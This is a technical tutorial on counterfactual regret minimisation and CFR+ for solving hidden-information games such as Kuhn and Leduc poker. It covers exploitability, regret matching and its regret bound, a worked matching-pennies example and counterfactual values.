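# Counterfactual regret minimisation and CFR+: solving two-player zero-sum games with hidden information

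## Games with hidden information, equilibrium and exploitability

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) is a method for computing near-optimal strategies in games where two players have directly opposed interests and each knows something the other does not. Poker is the usual example. A computer plays the game against itself many times, keeps a running score of how much better each alternative action would have done, and shifts its play towards the alternatives with good scores. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced the method in 2007 in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. Oskari Tammelin published a faster version, CFR+, in 2014. In 2015, Bowling, Burch and colleagues used CFR+ to compute a very nearly perfect strategy for two-player, fixed-bet Texas hold'em, which they reported in *Heads-up Limit Hold’em Poker is Solved*.

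Hidden information makes such games hard. In chess, both players see the whole position, so a program can in principle work backwards from the end of the game and solve each position separately. This does not work in poker, because the right action depends on what the opponent probably holds. That depends on how the opponent would have played each possible hand earlier, which in turn depends on what the opponent expects from the player.

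### The game tree and Kuhn poker

Game theorists describe these situations as extensive-form games, which are trees whose nodes are game states. Each state is a full record of everything that has happened since the start. At every state that does not end the game, either a player or chance moves next, and chance moves according to fixed, known probabilities. Each end state has a payoff for each player. In a zero-sum game the two payoffs always add up to zero, so whatever one player wins the other loses.

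Kuhn, in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, described in 1950 a poker game small enough to solve by hand, and researchers still test new algorithms on it. The deck has three cards: jack, queen and king. Both players put one chip in the pot, each draws a card in private, and the third card stays out of play. Player 1 then either passes or bets one more chip, and the players alternate until the betting stops. Passing when the opponent has bet is a fold, and gives up the pot. Betting when the opponent has bet is a call, and leads to a comparison of cards. Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, list the five ways a hand can go:

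| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | | higher card wins 1 chip |
| pass | bet | pass | player 2 wins 1 chip |
| pass | bet | bet | higher card wins 2 chips |
| bet | pass | | player 1 wins 1 chip |
| bet | bet | | higher card wins 2 chips |

With six possible deals and five betting sequences, there are thirty possible hands.

An information set is the set of all game states that the player to move cannot tell apart. When player 1 has just drawn the queen in Kuhn poker, player 2 has either the jack or the king, and these two states form one information set. Player 1 may have to act at two points (at the start, and after passing and seeing a bet) and can hold any of three cards, which makes six information sets. Player 2 also has six, three after a pass and three after a bet. The game therefore has 12 information sets, each containing two states.

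The algorithms also need perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they once knew. Formally, any two states in one of a player's information sets must have passed through the same sequence of that player's earlier information sets, with the same actions at each (Burch, 2017). Poker meets this condition because its rules do not force players to forget anything, although real players sometimes do.

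### Strategies and reach probabilities

A behavioural strategy gives a probability for each available action at each of a player's information sets. In Kuhn poker each player has six information sets with two actions each, so six numbers describe a player's strategy. Burch notes that, under perfect recall, behavioural strategies are equivalent to drawing one complete plan at random before the game and following it to the end.

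Fix a strategy for both players. The reach probability of a state *h* is the probability of arriving there, the product of the probabilities of all the moves on the path from the start. Grouping those moves by who makes them splits the product into shares:

π(*h*) = π₀(*h*) × π₁(*h*) × π₂(*h*)

π₀ is chance's contribution, and π₁ and π₂ are the players' contributions. Zinkevich and colleagues built CFR on this split, and recent implementations such as *GPU-CFR* (2026), which runs the algorithm on graphics processors, still use it.

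Suppose player 1 always opens with a pass when holding a queen, and that after a pass player 2 always bets a king and bets a jack one time in three. Player 1 holds the queen, has passed, and now faces a bet. Each deal has probability 1/6, so the state in which player 2 has the jack has reach probability 1/6 × 1 × 1/3 = 1/18, and the state in which player 2 has the king has reach probability 1/6 × 1 × 1 = 1/6. The king is three times as likely, so calling wins two chips a quarter of the time and loses two chips the rest of the time, for an average loss of one chip. Folding also loses one chip, so player 2's one-in-three bluff makes player 1 indifferent between calling and folding.

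Player 1's own share, the 1 in the middle of each product, is the same in both states. Under perfect recall this is true at every information set, because a player has made the same past moves in all the states they cannot tell apart. A player's own share therefore gives no information about which cards the opponent holds.

### Best responses and equilibrium

A best response to an opponent's strategy is any strategy that earns the most against it on average. Once the opponent's strategy is fixed, their moves act like chance events, and the player faces a one-person decision problem. There is therefore always a best response that involves no randomising (Schmid, 2021, *Search in Imperfect Information Games*).

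A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Every finite game with perfect recall has at least one. Kuhn found all the equilibria of his game. Player 2 has a single equilibrium strategy, which is to bet or call with the king whenever possible, bet the jack one time in three after a pass, call with the queen one time in three, and otherwise pass. Player 1 has a family of equilibrium strategies, which *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes using a number α between 0 and 1/3. Player 1 opens with a bet on the jack with probability α and on the king with probability 3α, never opens with a bet on the queen, and calls with the queen after passing with probability α + 1/3. Player 1 always folds the jack to a bet and always calls with the king. At equilibrium, player 1 loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand,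 whatever the value of α.

In a two-player zero-sum game, player 1 earns the same amount on average at every equilibrium, and this amount is called the value of the game. Let (σ₁, σ₂) be an equilibrium in which player 1 earns *v* on average. Since σ₂ is a best response to σ₁, no strategy earns player 2 more against σ₁, and because the game is zero-sum, none can push player 1 below *v*. Player 1 can therefore announce σ₁ in advance and still earn at least *v* on average against any opponent. By the same argument, σ₂ holds player 1 to at most *v*, so *v* is the most player 1 can guarantee. Every equilibrium gives both guarantees, so two equilibria with different values would contradict each other. Someone who plays an equilibrium strategy and takes each seat equally often therefore cannot lose on average against any opponent.

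The guarantee applies to average results, so an equilibrium player can still lose heavily in a single session. An equilibrium strategy also doesn't necessarily gain from an opponent's mistakes. Suppose player 2 follows the solution of Kuhn poker but never bluffs with the jack. Player 1, using the equilibrium strategy with α = 0, still loses 1/18 of a chip per hand. If player 1 knows about the change, they can do better by always folding the queen to a bet, which now always means a king, and always opening with a bet on the king. The jack then loses 1 chip on average, the queen breaks even, and the king earns 7/6. Averaged over the three cards, player 1 wins 1/18 of a chip per hand. Never bluffing with the jack therefore leaves player 2 worse off by 1/9 of a chip per hand against an opponent who adapts.

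Outside two-player zero-sum games, equilibria can have different values, and playing an equilibrium strategy is not always safe. Schmid's example is two drivers who meet at a crossroads. Both "you go, I stop" and "I go, you stop" are equilibria. If each driver follows the equilibrium they prefer, both go and they crash.

### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

Iterative algorithms like CFR approach an equilibrium without quite arriving, so their users need a measure of the remaining error. The natural one is the sum of what both players could gain by switching to a best response. Call it the gap. If *b*₁ and *b*₂ are best responses to σ₂ and σ₁, and *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the players' average payoffs, then

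gap = *u*₁(*b*₁, σ₂) + *u*₂(σ₁, *b*₂)

The payoffs under the current pair of strategies do not appear, since they add up to zero. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) notes that the gap can therefore be computed without knowing the value of the game. The gap is zero exactly at equilibrium. In the Kuhn example, with α = 0 for player 1 and no bluffs from player 2, each player's best response earns 1/18, so the gap is 1/9. Player 1 could gain all of this by switching to a best response, since player 2 is already playing one.

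From here on, exploitability means half the gap, which is 1/18 in that example. It is the average amount per hand that a player using the pair of strategies loses, relative to an equilibrium, when playing both seats equally often against perfect opponents. In a related notion, the ε-Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain more than ε by switching strategies. An ε-Nash equilibrium has exploitability of at most ε, but a pair with exploitability ε may let one player gain as much as 2ε, as happens in the Kuhn example.

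Papers measure exploitability differently, so readers comparing numbers across them need to check which definition each one uses. Burch's thesis and *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) use "exploitability" for half the gap, while *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates* (Burch, Moravcik and Schmid, 2018) and *Easy as ABCs* (2024) use it for the whole gap. The whole gap is also called "NashConv" or, in work closer to optimisation such as *IR-PRM+ with Previous-Utility Prediction* (2026), the "duality gap". *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) instead takes the larger of the two players' individual losses. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), a study that re-ran published algorithms, had to convert the original results to a common measure before comparing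 them. A factor of two matters little when exploitability falls a thousandfold, but it can reverse the ranking of two algorithms with similar final results.

Poker results have their own unit, mbb/g, which is thousandths of a big blind per game. The big blind is a forced opening bet that sets the size of the stakes, and a "game" is a single hand. Burch gives the example of a player who wins 2,000 chips over 1,000 games. If the big blind is 2 chips, the player wins 1,000 mbb/g, a very high rate, but if it is 100 chips, the player wins a modest 20 mbb/g. Zinkevich and colleagues used an older unit, thousandths of a small bet per hand. The small bet equals the big blind in limit hold'em, so their figures are the same in mbb/g. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/g on average, because they lose a whole big blind in one seat and half of one in the other.

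To decide what exploitability counts as small, Bowling and colleagues imagined a person playing 200 games an hour, twelve hours a day, for seventy years, or about 61 million games. The result of one game of limit hold'em has a standard deviation of around 5 big blinds, so luck alone gives the lifetime average a standard deviation of roughly 0.64 mbb/g. They set the threshold at 1.64 times that, the usual one-sided 95% test, and rounded it to 1 mbb/g. If a strategy is exploitable by less than this, even a perfect opponent who played against it for a lifetime would have at least a one-in-twenty chance of finishing behind.

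### Why listing whole strategies fails

The oldest way to solve such a game is to turn it into a table, the normal form. A deterministic strategy is a plan that specifies one action for every information set. The table has a row for each of player 1's plans and a column for each of player 2's, and each cell holds the average payoff for that pair of plans. Linear programming, a standard technique for optimising under linear constraints, then finds an equilibrium. In Kuhn poker, player 1 has three sensible instructions per card (always pass, pass and then call, bet at once), which makes 27 plans, and player 2 has four per card, which makes 64. Kuhn removed the obviously inferior plans, which reduced the table to eight rows and four columns.

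The number of plans multiplies with every new decision, so this approach quickly stops working. Burch notes that thirty yes-or-no decisions for each player give about a billion plans a side, and a table of a billion by a billion cells. Leduc hold'em, the next step up in most experiments, is still a toy game. It has six cards, in three ranks and two suits. Each player gets one private card and there is a round of betting, then one public card is dealt and there is a second round. Each round allows at most two bets. A player whose private card pairs the public card wins, and otherwise the higher card wins.

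The game has 288 information sets. Each betting round has six points at which a player must act. In the first round that player holds one of three ranks, which gives 18 information sets. The second round can follow any of five betting sequences, with nine combinations of private and public rank, which gives another 270. If each information set offered only two actions, there would be 2²⁸⁸, or about 5 × 10⁸⁶, ways to choose an action at every one, and Bowling and colleagues accordingly give the number of deterministic strategies as more than 10⁸⁶. That figure covers both players together. Each player has 144 of the information sets, and so at least 2 × 10⁴³ deterministic strategies, which is still too many to list.

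A behavioural strategy for the same game needs only a few hundred numbers, because the actions at each information set add to the total instead of multiplying it. Linear programming can take advantage of this through the sequence form, and CFR does so by minimising regret.

### Regret

Consider somebody who must choose repeatedly from the same few actions. In each round *t* every action *a* turns out to have some payoff *v*ₜ(*a*), which the player learns only after choosing. Let *w*ₜ be what the player earned in that round, or the average over the actions if the player randomised. The regret for an action after *T* rounds is how much more that action would have earned if the player had chosen it every time:

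*R*(*a*) = Σₜ (*v*ₜ(*a*) − *w*ₜ), summed over rounds 1 to *T*

The player's overall regret is the largest of these numbers. Neller and Lanctot work through two rounds of rock-paper-scissors played for one dollar each. In the first, the player shows rock and loses to paper. Paper would have drawn and scissors would have won, so the regrets are 0 for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. In the second, the player shows scissors and loses to rock, which adds 1 for rock, 2 for paper and 0 for scissors. The totals are now 1, 3 and 2, so the overall regret is 3, for paper. Playing paper in both rounds would have earned one dollar, from a draw and a win, whereas the player lost two dollars, a difference of three.

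Regret measures a player's result against that of the best single action, held for all the rounds. This standard is deliberately modest, because a player can hope to do about as well as the best fixed action, but not as well as if they chose the best action in each round with hindsight. Regret can be negative if the player switches actions at the right moments and beats every fixed action.

A method of choosing is regret-minimising if average regret, the total regret divided by the number of rounds *T*, goes to zero as *T* grows. This must hold for any sequence of payoffs within fixed bounds, including one picked by an adversary who knows the method and everything else except the outcome of the player's random draws. Total regret may keep growing, but more slowly than *T*.

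The same definition covers a whole game if we replace actions with complete strategies. A player's regret is then how much more the best single strategy would have won over *T* plays, against the same sequence of opposing strategies, than the player actually won. Keeping a running total for each strategy would require storing three numbers for rock-paper-scissors, but more than 10⁴³ for one player in Leduc hold'em.

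## Regret matching and why average play approaches equilibrium

Keeping a running regret for each action takes little computation when there are only a few actions, but the player still needs a rule for turning those totals into the next choice. The simplest candidate is to play the action with the highest regret. Farina (2024), in *Learning in games*, gives an example where this rule fails badly. The payoffs of the two actions are (0, 1/2) in the first round, then alternate between (1, 0) and (0, 1). A player who starts with the first action and then follows the rule picks the wrong action every time. After 100 rounds, this player's total payoff is 0, while always playing the first action would have given 50.

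Regret matching spreads the choice over several actions. Each action gets a probability proportional to its regret, and actions with negative regret get none. Let *R*ₜ(*a*) be the regret for action *a* after *t* rounds, and let *R*ₜ⁺(*a*) be the same number with negative values replaced by zero. In round *t* the player chooses *a* with probability

σₜ(*a*) = *R*ₜ₋₁⁺(*a*) / Σ_b *R*ₜ₋₁⁺(*b*)

where the sum runs over all the actions *b*. If no regret is positive, the player may do anything, and most programs then play every action equally often. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the totals after two rounds were 1 for rock, 3 for paper and 2 for scissors. A player using regret matching would therefore show rock with probability 1/6, paper with probability 1/2 and scissors with probability 1/3 in the third round.

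The mathematics behind the rule comes from David Blackwell, whose paper *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* (1956) concerns repeated games in which each payoff is a list of numbers. Tammelin, Burch and colleagues, in *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* (2015), credit Blackwell with the rule itself. The name comes from Hart and Mas-Colell's *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (2000), but the main procedure in that paper is different. Each player calculates how much more they would have earned by playing some alternative every time they used their most recent action. They switch to the alternative with probability proportional to that amount, and otherwise repeat the last action. If everyone in a game does this, the record of joint play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, a referee privately recommends an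 action to each player, and nobody gains by disobeying.

The rule that CFR uses appears in the discussion at the end of the same paper as a particularly simple alternative. Hart and Mas-Colell omit its proof because it resembles one they have already given. They credit Hannan's 1957 result for the underlying guarantee that average regret approaches zero whatever the opponents do.

### Why the regret stays small

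Let *L* be the largest difference that can occur between the payoffs of two actions in the same round, and let |*A*| be the number of actions. After *T* rounds of regret matching, the overall regret is at most

*L* √(|*A*| *T*)

for any sequence of payoffs. Average regret is then at most *L* √(|*A*| / *T*), which goes to zero.

The proof follows a single number, the sum of the squared positive regrets:

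*S*ₜ = Σₐ *R*ₜ⁺(*a*)²

Round *t* adds *d*ₜ(*a*) = *v*ₜ(*a*) − *w*ₜ to the regret for *a*, where, as before, *v*ₜ(*a*) is the action's payoff and *w*ₜ is what the player earned.

First, for every action,

*R*ₜ⁺(*a*)² ≤ (*R*ₜ₋₁⁺(*a*) + *d*ₜ(*a*))²

If the new regret is zero or negative, the left side is zero and the inequality holds. If it is positive, it equals *R*ₜ₋₁(*a*) + *d*ₜ(*a*). Replacing the old regret by its positive part cannot make this sum smaller, so the square does not decrease either.

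Second, expand the square and add up over the actions:

*S*ₜ ≤ *S*ₜ₋₁ + 2 Σₐ *R*ₜ₋₁⁺(*a*) *d*ₜ(*a*) + Σₐ *d*ₜ(*a*)²

Third, the middle term is zero. Under regret matching, the old positive regrets are the probabilities σₜ(*a*) multiplied by a common factor, namely their own sum. The middle term is therefore a multiple of

Σₐ σₜ(*a*) (*v*ₜ(*a*) − *w*ₜ) = *w*ₜ − *w*ₜ = 0

because *w*ₜ is by definition the average of the payoffs under those probabilities. If all the old positive regrets were zero, the term vanishes anyway. This step is the reason for choosing probabilities proportional to regret: the player's gains on some actions relative to the average exactly cancel the losses on others, however the opponent sets the payoffs.

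Fourth, *w*ₜ is an average of payoffs that all lie within *L* of *v*ₜ(*a*), so each *d*ₜ(*a*) is at most *L* in absolute value, and the last term is at most |*A*| *L*². Since *S* starts at zero and grows by at most |*A*| *L*² per round, it is at most *T* |*A*| *L*² after *T* rounds. No single regret can exceed the square root of *S*, which gives the bound.

In Farina's alternating example, *L* is 1, so after 100 rounds a player using regret matching has a regret of at most √200, or about 14. The player who chose the action with the highest regret each round has a regret of 50.

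Some sources state the bound with too small a constant. Farina's notes and Lazarsfeld's *Regret Matching and Blackwell Approachbility* (2025) give √(|*A*| *T*) for payoffs between −1 and 1. Two payoffs in that interval can differ by 2, so *L* is 2 and the bound should be twice as large. Both sets of notes allow any opening choice, so a player can open with an action that pays −1 when the only other action pays 1. The player's regret after one round is then 2, which exceeds the stated bound of √2.

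Kroer (2020), in *Blackwell Approachability and Regret Matching*, derives the rule from Blackwell's geometric argument. With two actions, the average regrets are a point in a plane, and the player wants to bring that point to the lower-left quadrant, where neither regret is positive. If the point is outside, the shortest line from the quadrant to the point runs in the direction given by the positive regrets. Blackwell's method is to play so that the next round's regrets, whatever the opponent does, fall on or behind the boundary at right angles to that line. Averaging in such a round moves the point closer to the quadrant. Playing in proportion to positive regret puts the next regrets exactly on the boundary, which is equivalent to the middle term vanishing. The squared distances then add as in Pythagoras' theorem, so total regret grows like √*T* instead of *T*.

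No rule can guarantee regret of a lower order than √*T* in general. Suppose two actions each have a payoff of 1 or −1 in every round, decided by separate tosses of a fair coin. Any way of playing has an expected total of zero, but after *T* rounds the luckier action's total will typically be of order √*T*. Schmid notes that this limit applies to payoffs an adversary might choose. The setting is easier when two copies of an algorithm play each other, and some later methods do better there.

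### From regret to equilibrium

So far the player has faced an arbitrary sequence of payoffs. A two-player zero-sum game can be solved by having both players use a regret-minimising rule against each other. In each round, both choose a strategy, then each works out what every one of their actions would have earned on average against the other's strategy. Both update their regrets simultaneously, using the same pair of strategies.

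Let *x*ₜ and *y*ₜ be the strategies of players 1 and 2 in round *t*, and let *u*(*x*, *y*) be player 1's average payoff. Let *x̄* and *ȳ* be the plain averages of the strategies over all *T* rounds. Player 1's regret is then

*R*₁ = max over *x* of Σₜ *u*(*x*, *y*ₜ) − Σₜ *u*(*x*ₜ, *y*ₜ)

Against a series of opposing strategies, a fixed strategy earns in total exactly *T* times what it earns against their average. Three rounds against an opponent who shows heads with probability 1, 1 and 0 are worth as much as three rounds against one who always shows heads with probability 2/3. The first sum is therefore *T* *u*(*x*, *ȳ*). Player 2 wants player 1's payoff to be small, and the same step gives both regrets:

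*R*₁ = *T* max over *x* of *u*(*x*, *ȳ*) − Σₜ *u*(*x*ₜ, *y*ₜ)

*R*₂ = Σₜ *u*(*x*ₜ, *y*ₜ) − *T* min over *y* of *u*(*x̄*, *y*)

When we add the two lines, the sums over actual play cancel. What remains on the right is *T* times the gap of the pair (*x̄*, *ȳ*), that is, what a best response earns against *ȳ* minus what player 1's average strategy earns against its own worst opponent. So

gap(*x̄*, *ȳ*) = (*R*₁ + *R*₂) / *T*

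If both players' average regrets are at most ε, the gap is at most 2ε and the exploitability is at most ε. The gap equals the sum of the two average regrets, so this sum measures the error of the average strategies exactly. The cancellation behind this equality requires both regrets to refer to the same pairs of strategies, so it can fail when the players update in turn.

If both players use regret matching, the gap after *T* rounds is at most *L* (√|*A*₁| + √|*A*₂|) / √*T*, where *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the players' sets of actions. Halving this bound takes four times as many rounds. To compute the average strategies, a program only has to keep a running total of each player's strategies alongside the regrets and divide that total by *T* at the end.

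The theorem uses average strategies because regret is summed over the whole history, and a fixed alternative earns the same average payoff against the opponent's past strategies as against their average. The latest pair (*x*ₜ, *y*ₜ) contributes only one of the *T* terms, so it can be very bad without raising the average regret much. When one player leans towards an action, the other builds up regret for not playing the best reply and shifts towards it, which in time makes the first player's choice a bad one. Farina plots a small game in which two other regret-minimising methods behave similarly, with the strategies circling while their average settles down. Tammelin and colleagues likewise found that the current strategy of CFR does not converge to an equilibrium in practice, and no theorem guarantees that it will.

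### Seven rounds of matching pennies

Matching pennies is small enough to work through by hand because each player has only two actions. Both players secretly place a coin heads or tails up, then reveal it. Tammelin and colleagues used a skewed version in which the row player wins 1 if both coins show heads, wins 4 if both show tails, and loses 2 otherwise. The column player's payoffs are the negatives of these.

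If the column player shows heads with probability *q*, the row player earns 3*q* − 2 on average from heads and 4 − 6*q* from tails. Both are zero when *q* is 2/3. The same calculation for the other side gives the same answer, so at equilibrium both players show heads two-thirds of the time and the value of the game is zero.

Both players begin with no regrets, so each shows heads half the time. The row player's heads then earns −0.5 and tails earns 1, for an average of 0.25, so the regrets are −0.75 for heads and 0.75 for tails. The column player's heads earns 0.5 and tails earns −1, which gives the opposite regrets. In the second round the row player therefore always shows tails and the column player always shows heads. The row player loses 2 and would have won 1 with heads, so the row player's regret for heads rises by 3. The column player wins 2 and would have lost 4 with tails, so the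 column player's regret for tails falls by 6, to −6.75.

The table lists each pair of regrets after each round, with heads first and then tails. The last two columns give the gap of the average strategies up to that round and the gap of the pair of strategies used in that round.

| Round | Row: chance of heads | Column: chance of heads | Row regrets | Column regrets | Gap, average | Gap, current |
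|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.75, 0.75 | 0.75, −0.75 | 1.50 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2.25, 0.75 | 0.75, −6.75 | 1.50 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 3, −1.5 | 0.75, −6 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 3, −4.5 | 0.75, −3 | 0.94 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 3, −7.5 | 0.75, 0 | 0.75 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 3, −10.5 | 0.75, 3 | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.2 | 3, −6.3 | −1.65, 3.6 | 0.94 | 4.8 |

The row player enters round 3 with positive regrets of 2.25 and 0.75, and the round changes them by 0.75 and −2.25. Multiplying each regret by its change gives 1.69 and −1.69, which sum to zero, as the third step of the proof requires.

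From round 3 onwards the row player mostly shows heads, so the column player would do better with tails. But the column player's regret for tails is −6.75 after round 2, and the rule gives tails no probability until that total is positive. It rises by 0.75 in round 3 and by 3 in each of rounds 4 and 5, which brings it only to zero. After round 6 it is 3, against 0.75 for heads, so in round 7 the column player shows tails with probability 3/3.75, or 0.8. The column player has shown heads in rounds 3 to 6, the worse choice each time, because tails would have done badly in one earlier round. RM+ removes this delay by resetting negative totals to zero.

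The same thing then happens to the row player. Heads is now the wrong choice, but the regret for tails has fallen to −10.5, so the row player does not return to tails until round 10.

Meanwhile the average strategies do reasonably well. Over the seven rounds the row player has shown heads with an average probability of 0.75 and the column player with 0.81, both close to 2/3. The gap of these averages is 0.94, which equals the sum of the largest regrets, 3 and 3.6, divided by seven. In round 7 the row player always shows heads and the column player mostly shows tails, and these current strategies have a gap of 4.8, the worst so far. The gap of the averages does not fall steadily either, and rises between rounds 5 and 6 because the column player is still showing heads.

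The proven bound is very loose here. Because the payoffs of two actions can differ by as much as 6, it guarantees an exploitability of 0.001 only after 72 million rounds. Tammelin and colleagues first reached that level after 3,539 iterations of CFR, which reduces to regret matching when each player makes a single decision. They also saw the exploitability of the average strategy fluctuate strongly as it fell.

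### No learning rate

Most other regret-minimising methods require choosing a parameter. The best known, Hedge, also called multiplicative weights, gives each action a probability proportional to exp(η*R*(*a*)), where η is the learning rate. A small η makes the player slow to react, and a large one makes Hedge behave almost like always playing the action with the highest regret. The right value depends on the number of rounds *T* and the size of the payoffs. Farina gives η = √(log |*A*| / *T*) for payoffs between −1 and 1.

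Regret matching has no learning rate to set. If we multiply all the payoffs by 100, every regret also grows by a factor of 100, which cancels when we divide by the sum. The row player in matching pennies enters round 3 with regrets of 2.25 and 0.75, and shows heads with probability 0.75 whether the stakes are in dollars or cents. With these regrets in dollars and a learning rate of 1, Hedge would show heads with probability 0.82. At the same learning rate, it would show heads practically always if we counted the stakes in cents, and about half the time if we counted them in hundreds of dollars.

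Regret matching has a weaker worst-case bound than Hedge. Its bound grows with √|*A*|, while Hedge's grows with √(log |*A*|). For 1,000 actions, the two factors are about 32 and 2.6. The difference matters little in limit poker, where a player never has more than three actions at a time, and Farina notes that regret matching tends to do better in practice. In one test by Tammelin and colleagues, on random games with 1,000 actions per player, CFR reached an exploitability of 0.001 in 510 iterations, fewer than it needed for matching pennies. Random games of that size are easy in one respect, though. The starting strategies mix all the actions equally, which averages out the random payoffs, so they are already fairly close to equilibrium.

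Regret matching's insensitivity to the scale of payoffs is especially useful in CFR, which runs a separate regret minimiser at every information set. The payoffs at each one are weighted by how likely chance and the opponent are to lead play there, so their typical size can differ greatly between common and rare situations. Limit hold'em has more than 10¹³ information sets, even after merging hands that differ only in their suits. Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms*, identify the lack of parameters to tune as a central practical advantage of regret matching and its relatives.

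Regret-matching methods are no longer the only ones that need no parameter. Schmid mentions parameter-free versions of Hedge, and *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* (2026) presents a Hedge variant that adjusts its learning rate to the payoffs seen so far. An earlier adaptive method with a fast convergence guarantee capped the learning rate at a constant, and choosing that constant required knowing the largest payoff in advance. The new variant removes the cap and still converges fast in two-player zero-sum games.

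## Counterfactual regret: minimising regret one information set at a time

Regret matching needs a payoff for every action, but in a game with many decisions the payoff of a single action is not obvious. Calling a bet late in a poker hand earns something only in the hands that get that far, and how many do depends on chance, the opponent and the player's own earlier choices. Zinkevich and colleagues found a way to assign these payoffs so that a player with low regret at every information set also has low regret for the whole strategy. CFR can therefore run a separate copy of regret matching at each set.

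### Counterfactual value

Let *I* be one of player 1's information sets and *a* an action available there. Write *e*(*h*, *a*) for player 1's average payoff if the game has reached the state *h*, player 1 takes *a*, and both players then follow their current strategies to the end. The counterfactual value of *a* is

*v*(*I*, *a*) = Σ_h π₀(*h*) × π₂(*h*) × *e*(*h*, *a*), summed over the states *h* in *I*

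The weight π₀(*h*) × π₂(*h*) is the probability that chance and the opponent lead to *h*. It leaves out player 1's own contribution, π₁(*h*), as if player 1 had played to reach *I*. Burch explains that the value is called counterfactual because it concerns what would have happened if the player had done so instead of following their strategy. Player 2's counterfactual values use player 2's payoffs, with π₁ in place of π₂.

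In the earlier Kuhn example, player 1 holds the queen, has passed, and faces a bet from an opponent who always bets the king and bets the jack one time in three. The weights are 1/18 for the jack and 1/6 for the king. Calling has the counterfactual value 2 × 1/18 − 2 × 1/6 = −2/9, and folding has −1/18 − 1/6 = −2/9. Both actions lose one chip on average, as before, but the counterfactual value multiplies that loss by 2/9, the probability that chance and player 2 bring about the situation. If they rarely bring about a situation, its counterfactual values are small and mistakes there matter little.

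Let σ(*I*, *a*) be the probability that the current strategy gives to *a*. The value of the current strategy at *I* is the average over the actions,

*w*(*I*) = Σ_a σ(*I*, *a*) × *v*(*I*, *a*)

and the counterfactual regret for *a* in one iteration is the difference

*r*(*I*, *a*) = *v*(*I*, *a*) − *w*(*I*)

The cumulative regret *R*(*I*, *a*) is the sum of *r*ₜ(*I*, *a*) over the iterations *t*. Regret matching computes the next strategy at *I* from these totals.

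Some sources apply the weight at a different step. Zinkevich and colleagues divide the value by the total weight of the information set, then multiply the regret by the same number. *A Generalized Extensive-Form Fictitious Play Algorithm* (2023) points out that this is unnecessary because the two cancel. Zinkevich and colleagues also keep average regrets, which differ from cumulative ones by the factor *T* and lead to the same strategies.

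### The first iteration in Kuhn poker

Both players start with no regrets, so every action has probability one half. Suppose player 1 holds the queen. Player 2 has the jack or the king, and each of these deals has probability 1/6.

If player 1 bets, player 2 folds half the time, which wins player 1 one chip. The other half of the time player 2 calls, which wins player 1 two chips against the jack and loses two against the king. The average payoff is 3/2 against the jack and −1/2 against the king, so

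*v*(queen, bet) = 1/6 × 3/2 + 1/6 × (−1/2) = 1/6

If player 1 passes, player 2 passes too half the time, and player 1 wins one chip from the jack or loses one to the king. Otherwise player 2 bets, and player 1 folds or calls with equal probability. That earns 1/2 on average against the jack and −3/2 against the king. Combining the two cases gives 3/4 against the jack and −5/4 against the king, so

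*v*(queen, pass) = 1/6 × 3/4 + 1/6 × (−5/4) = −1/12

The current strategy bets and passes with equal probability and has a value of 1/24. The regrets are 1/6 − 1/24 = +1/8 for betting and −1/12 − 1/24 = −1/8 for passing. The table gives the same calculation for all six of player 1's information sets. After a bet from player 2, "pass" means fold and "bet" means call.

| Player 1's information set | Value of pass | Value of bet | Value of current strategy | Regret for pass | Regret for bet |
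|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack, at the start | −5/12 | −1/6 | −7/24 | −1/8 | +1/8 |
| Queen, at the start | −1/12 | 1/6 | 1/24 | −1/8 | +1/8 |
| King, at the start | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/8 | −1/8 | +1/8 |
| Jack, after passing and facing a bet | −1/6 | −1/3 | −1/4 | +1/12 | −1/12 |
| Queen, after passing and facing a bet | −1/6 | 0 | −1/12 | −1/12 | +1/12 |
| King, after passing and facing a bet | −1/6 | 1/3 | 1/12 | −1/4 | +1/4 |

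Only one action at each information set has positive regret, so in the second iteration player 1 opens with a bet on every card. No equilibrium strategy opens with a bet on the queen. Player 1's new strategy responds to a player 2 who folds and calls at random, but the same calculation now makes player 2 bet after every pass, fold the jack to a bet, and call with the queen and the king. This second pair of strategies has an exploitability of 1/3 of a chip, not much better than the 11/24 of random play.

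The correction starts in the second iteration, when betting the queen wins one chip from the jack and loses two to the king, for a counterfactual value of −1/6, while passing and then calling has value 0. The regret for passing the queen rises from −1/8 to +1/24 and the regret for betting it stays at 1/8, so in the third iteration player 1 bets the queen with probability only 3/4.

### Leaving out the player's own reach

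In the second iteration player 1 never passes, and so never faces a bet after passing. The regrets at the three information sets where that would happen still change, because the counterfactual weight excludes player 1's own reach probability, which is zero here. With the queen, folding to the bet now has a counterfactual value of −1/3 and calling has 0, so the regret for folding falls from −1/12 to −5/12.

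Such unvisited sets must be updated because their current strategies determine the values computed for earlier actions. Suppose a player can leave a game for a payoff of 0, or stay and then choose left or right, with payoffs that depend on an opponent's hidden choice. In the first round left pays 0 and right pays −4, and in every later round left pays −1 and right pays 1. The player begins by choosing at random. After the first round, the regrets favour leaving at the first decision and left at the second. If the second decision is not updated while it goes unvisited, the player keeps left as the strategy there and leaves in every round from the second on, even though staying and choosing right would pay 1.

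If the program weighted regrets by the player's own reach, the later decision would now have weight zero, so the player would always plan to choose left there. Staying would then look worth −1, and the player would never return to that decision. Staying and choosing right earns 1 in every round from the second, so the player's regret would grow by 1 each round and the average regret would approach 1 instead of 0.

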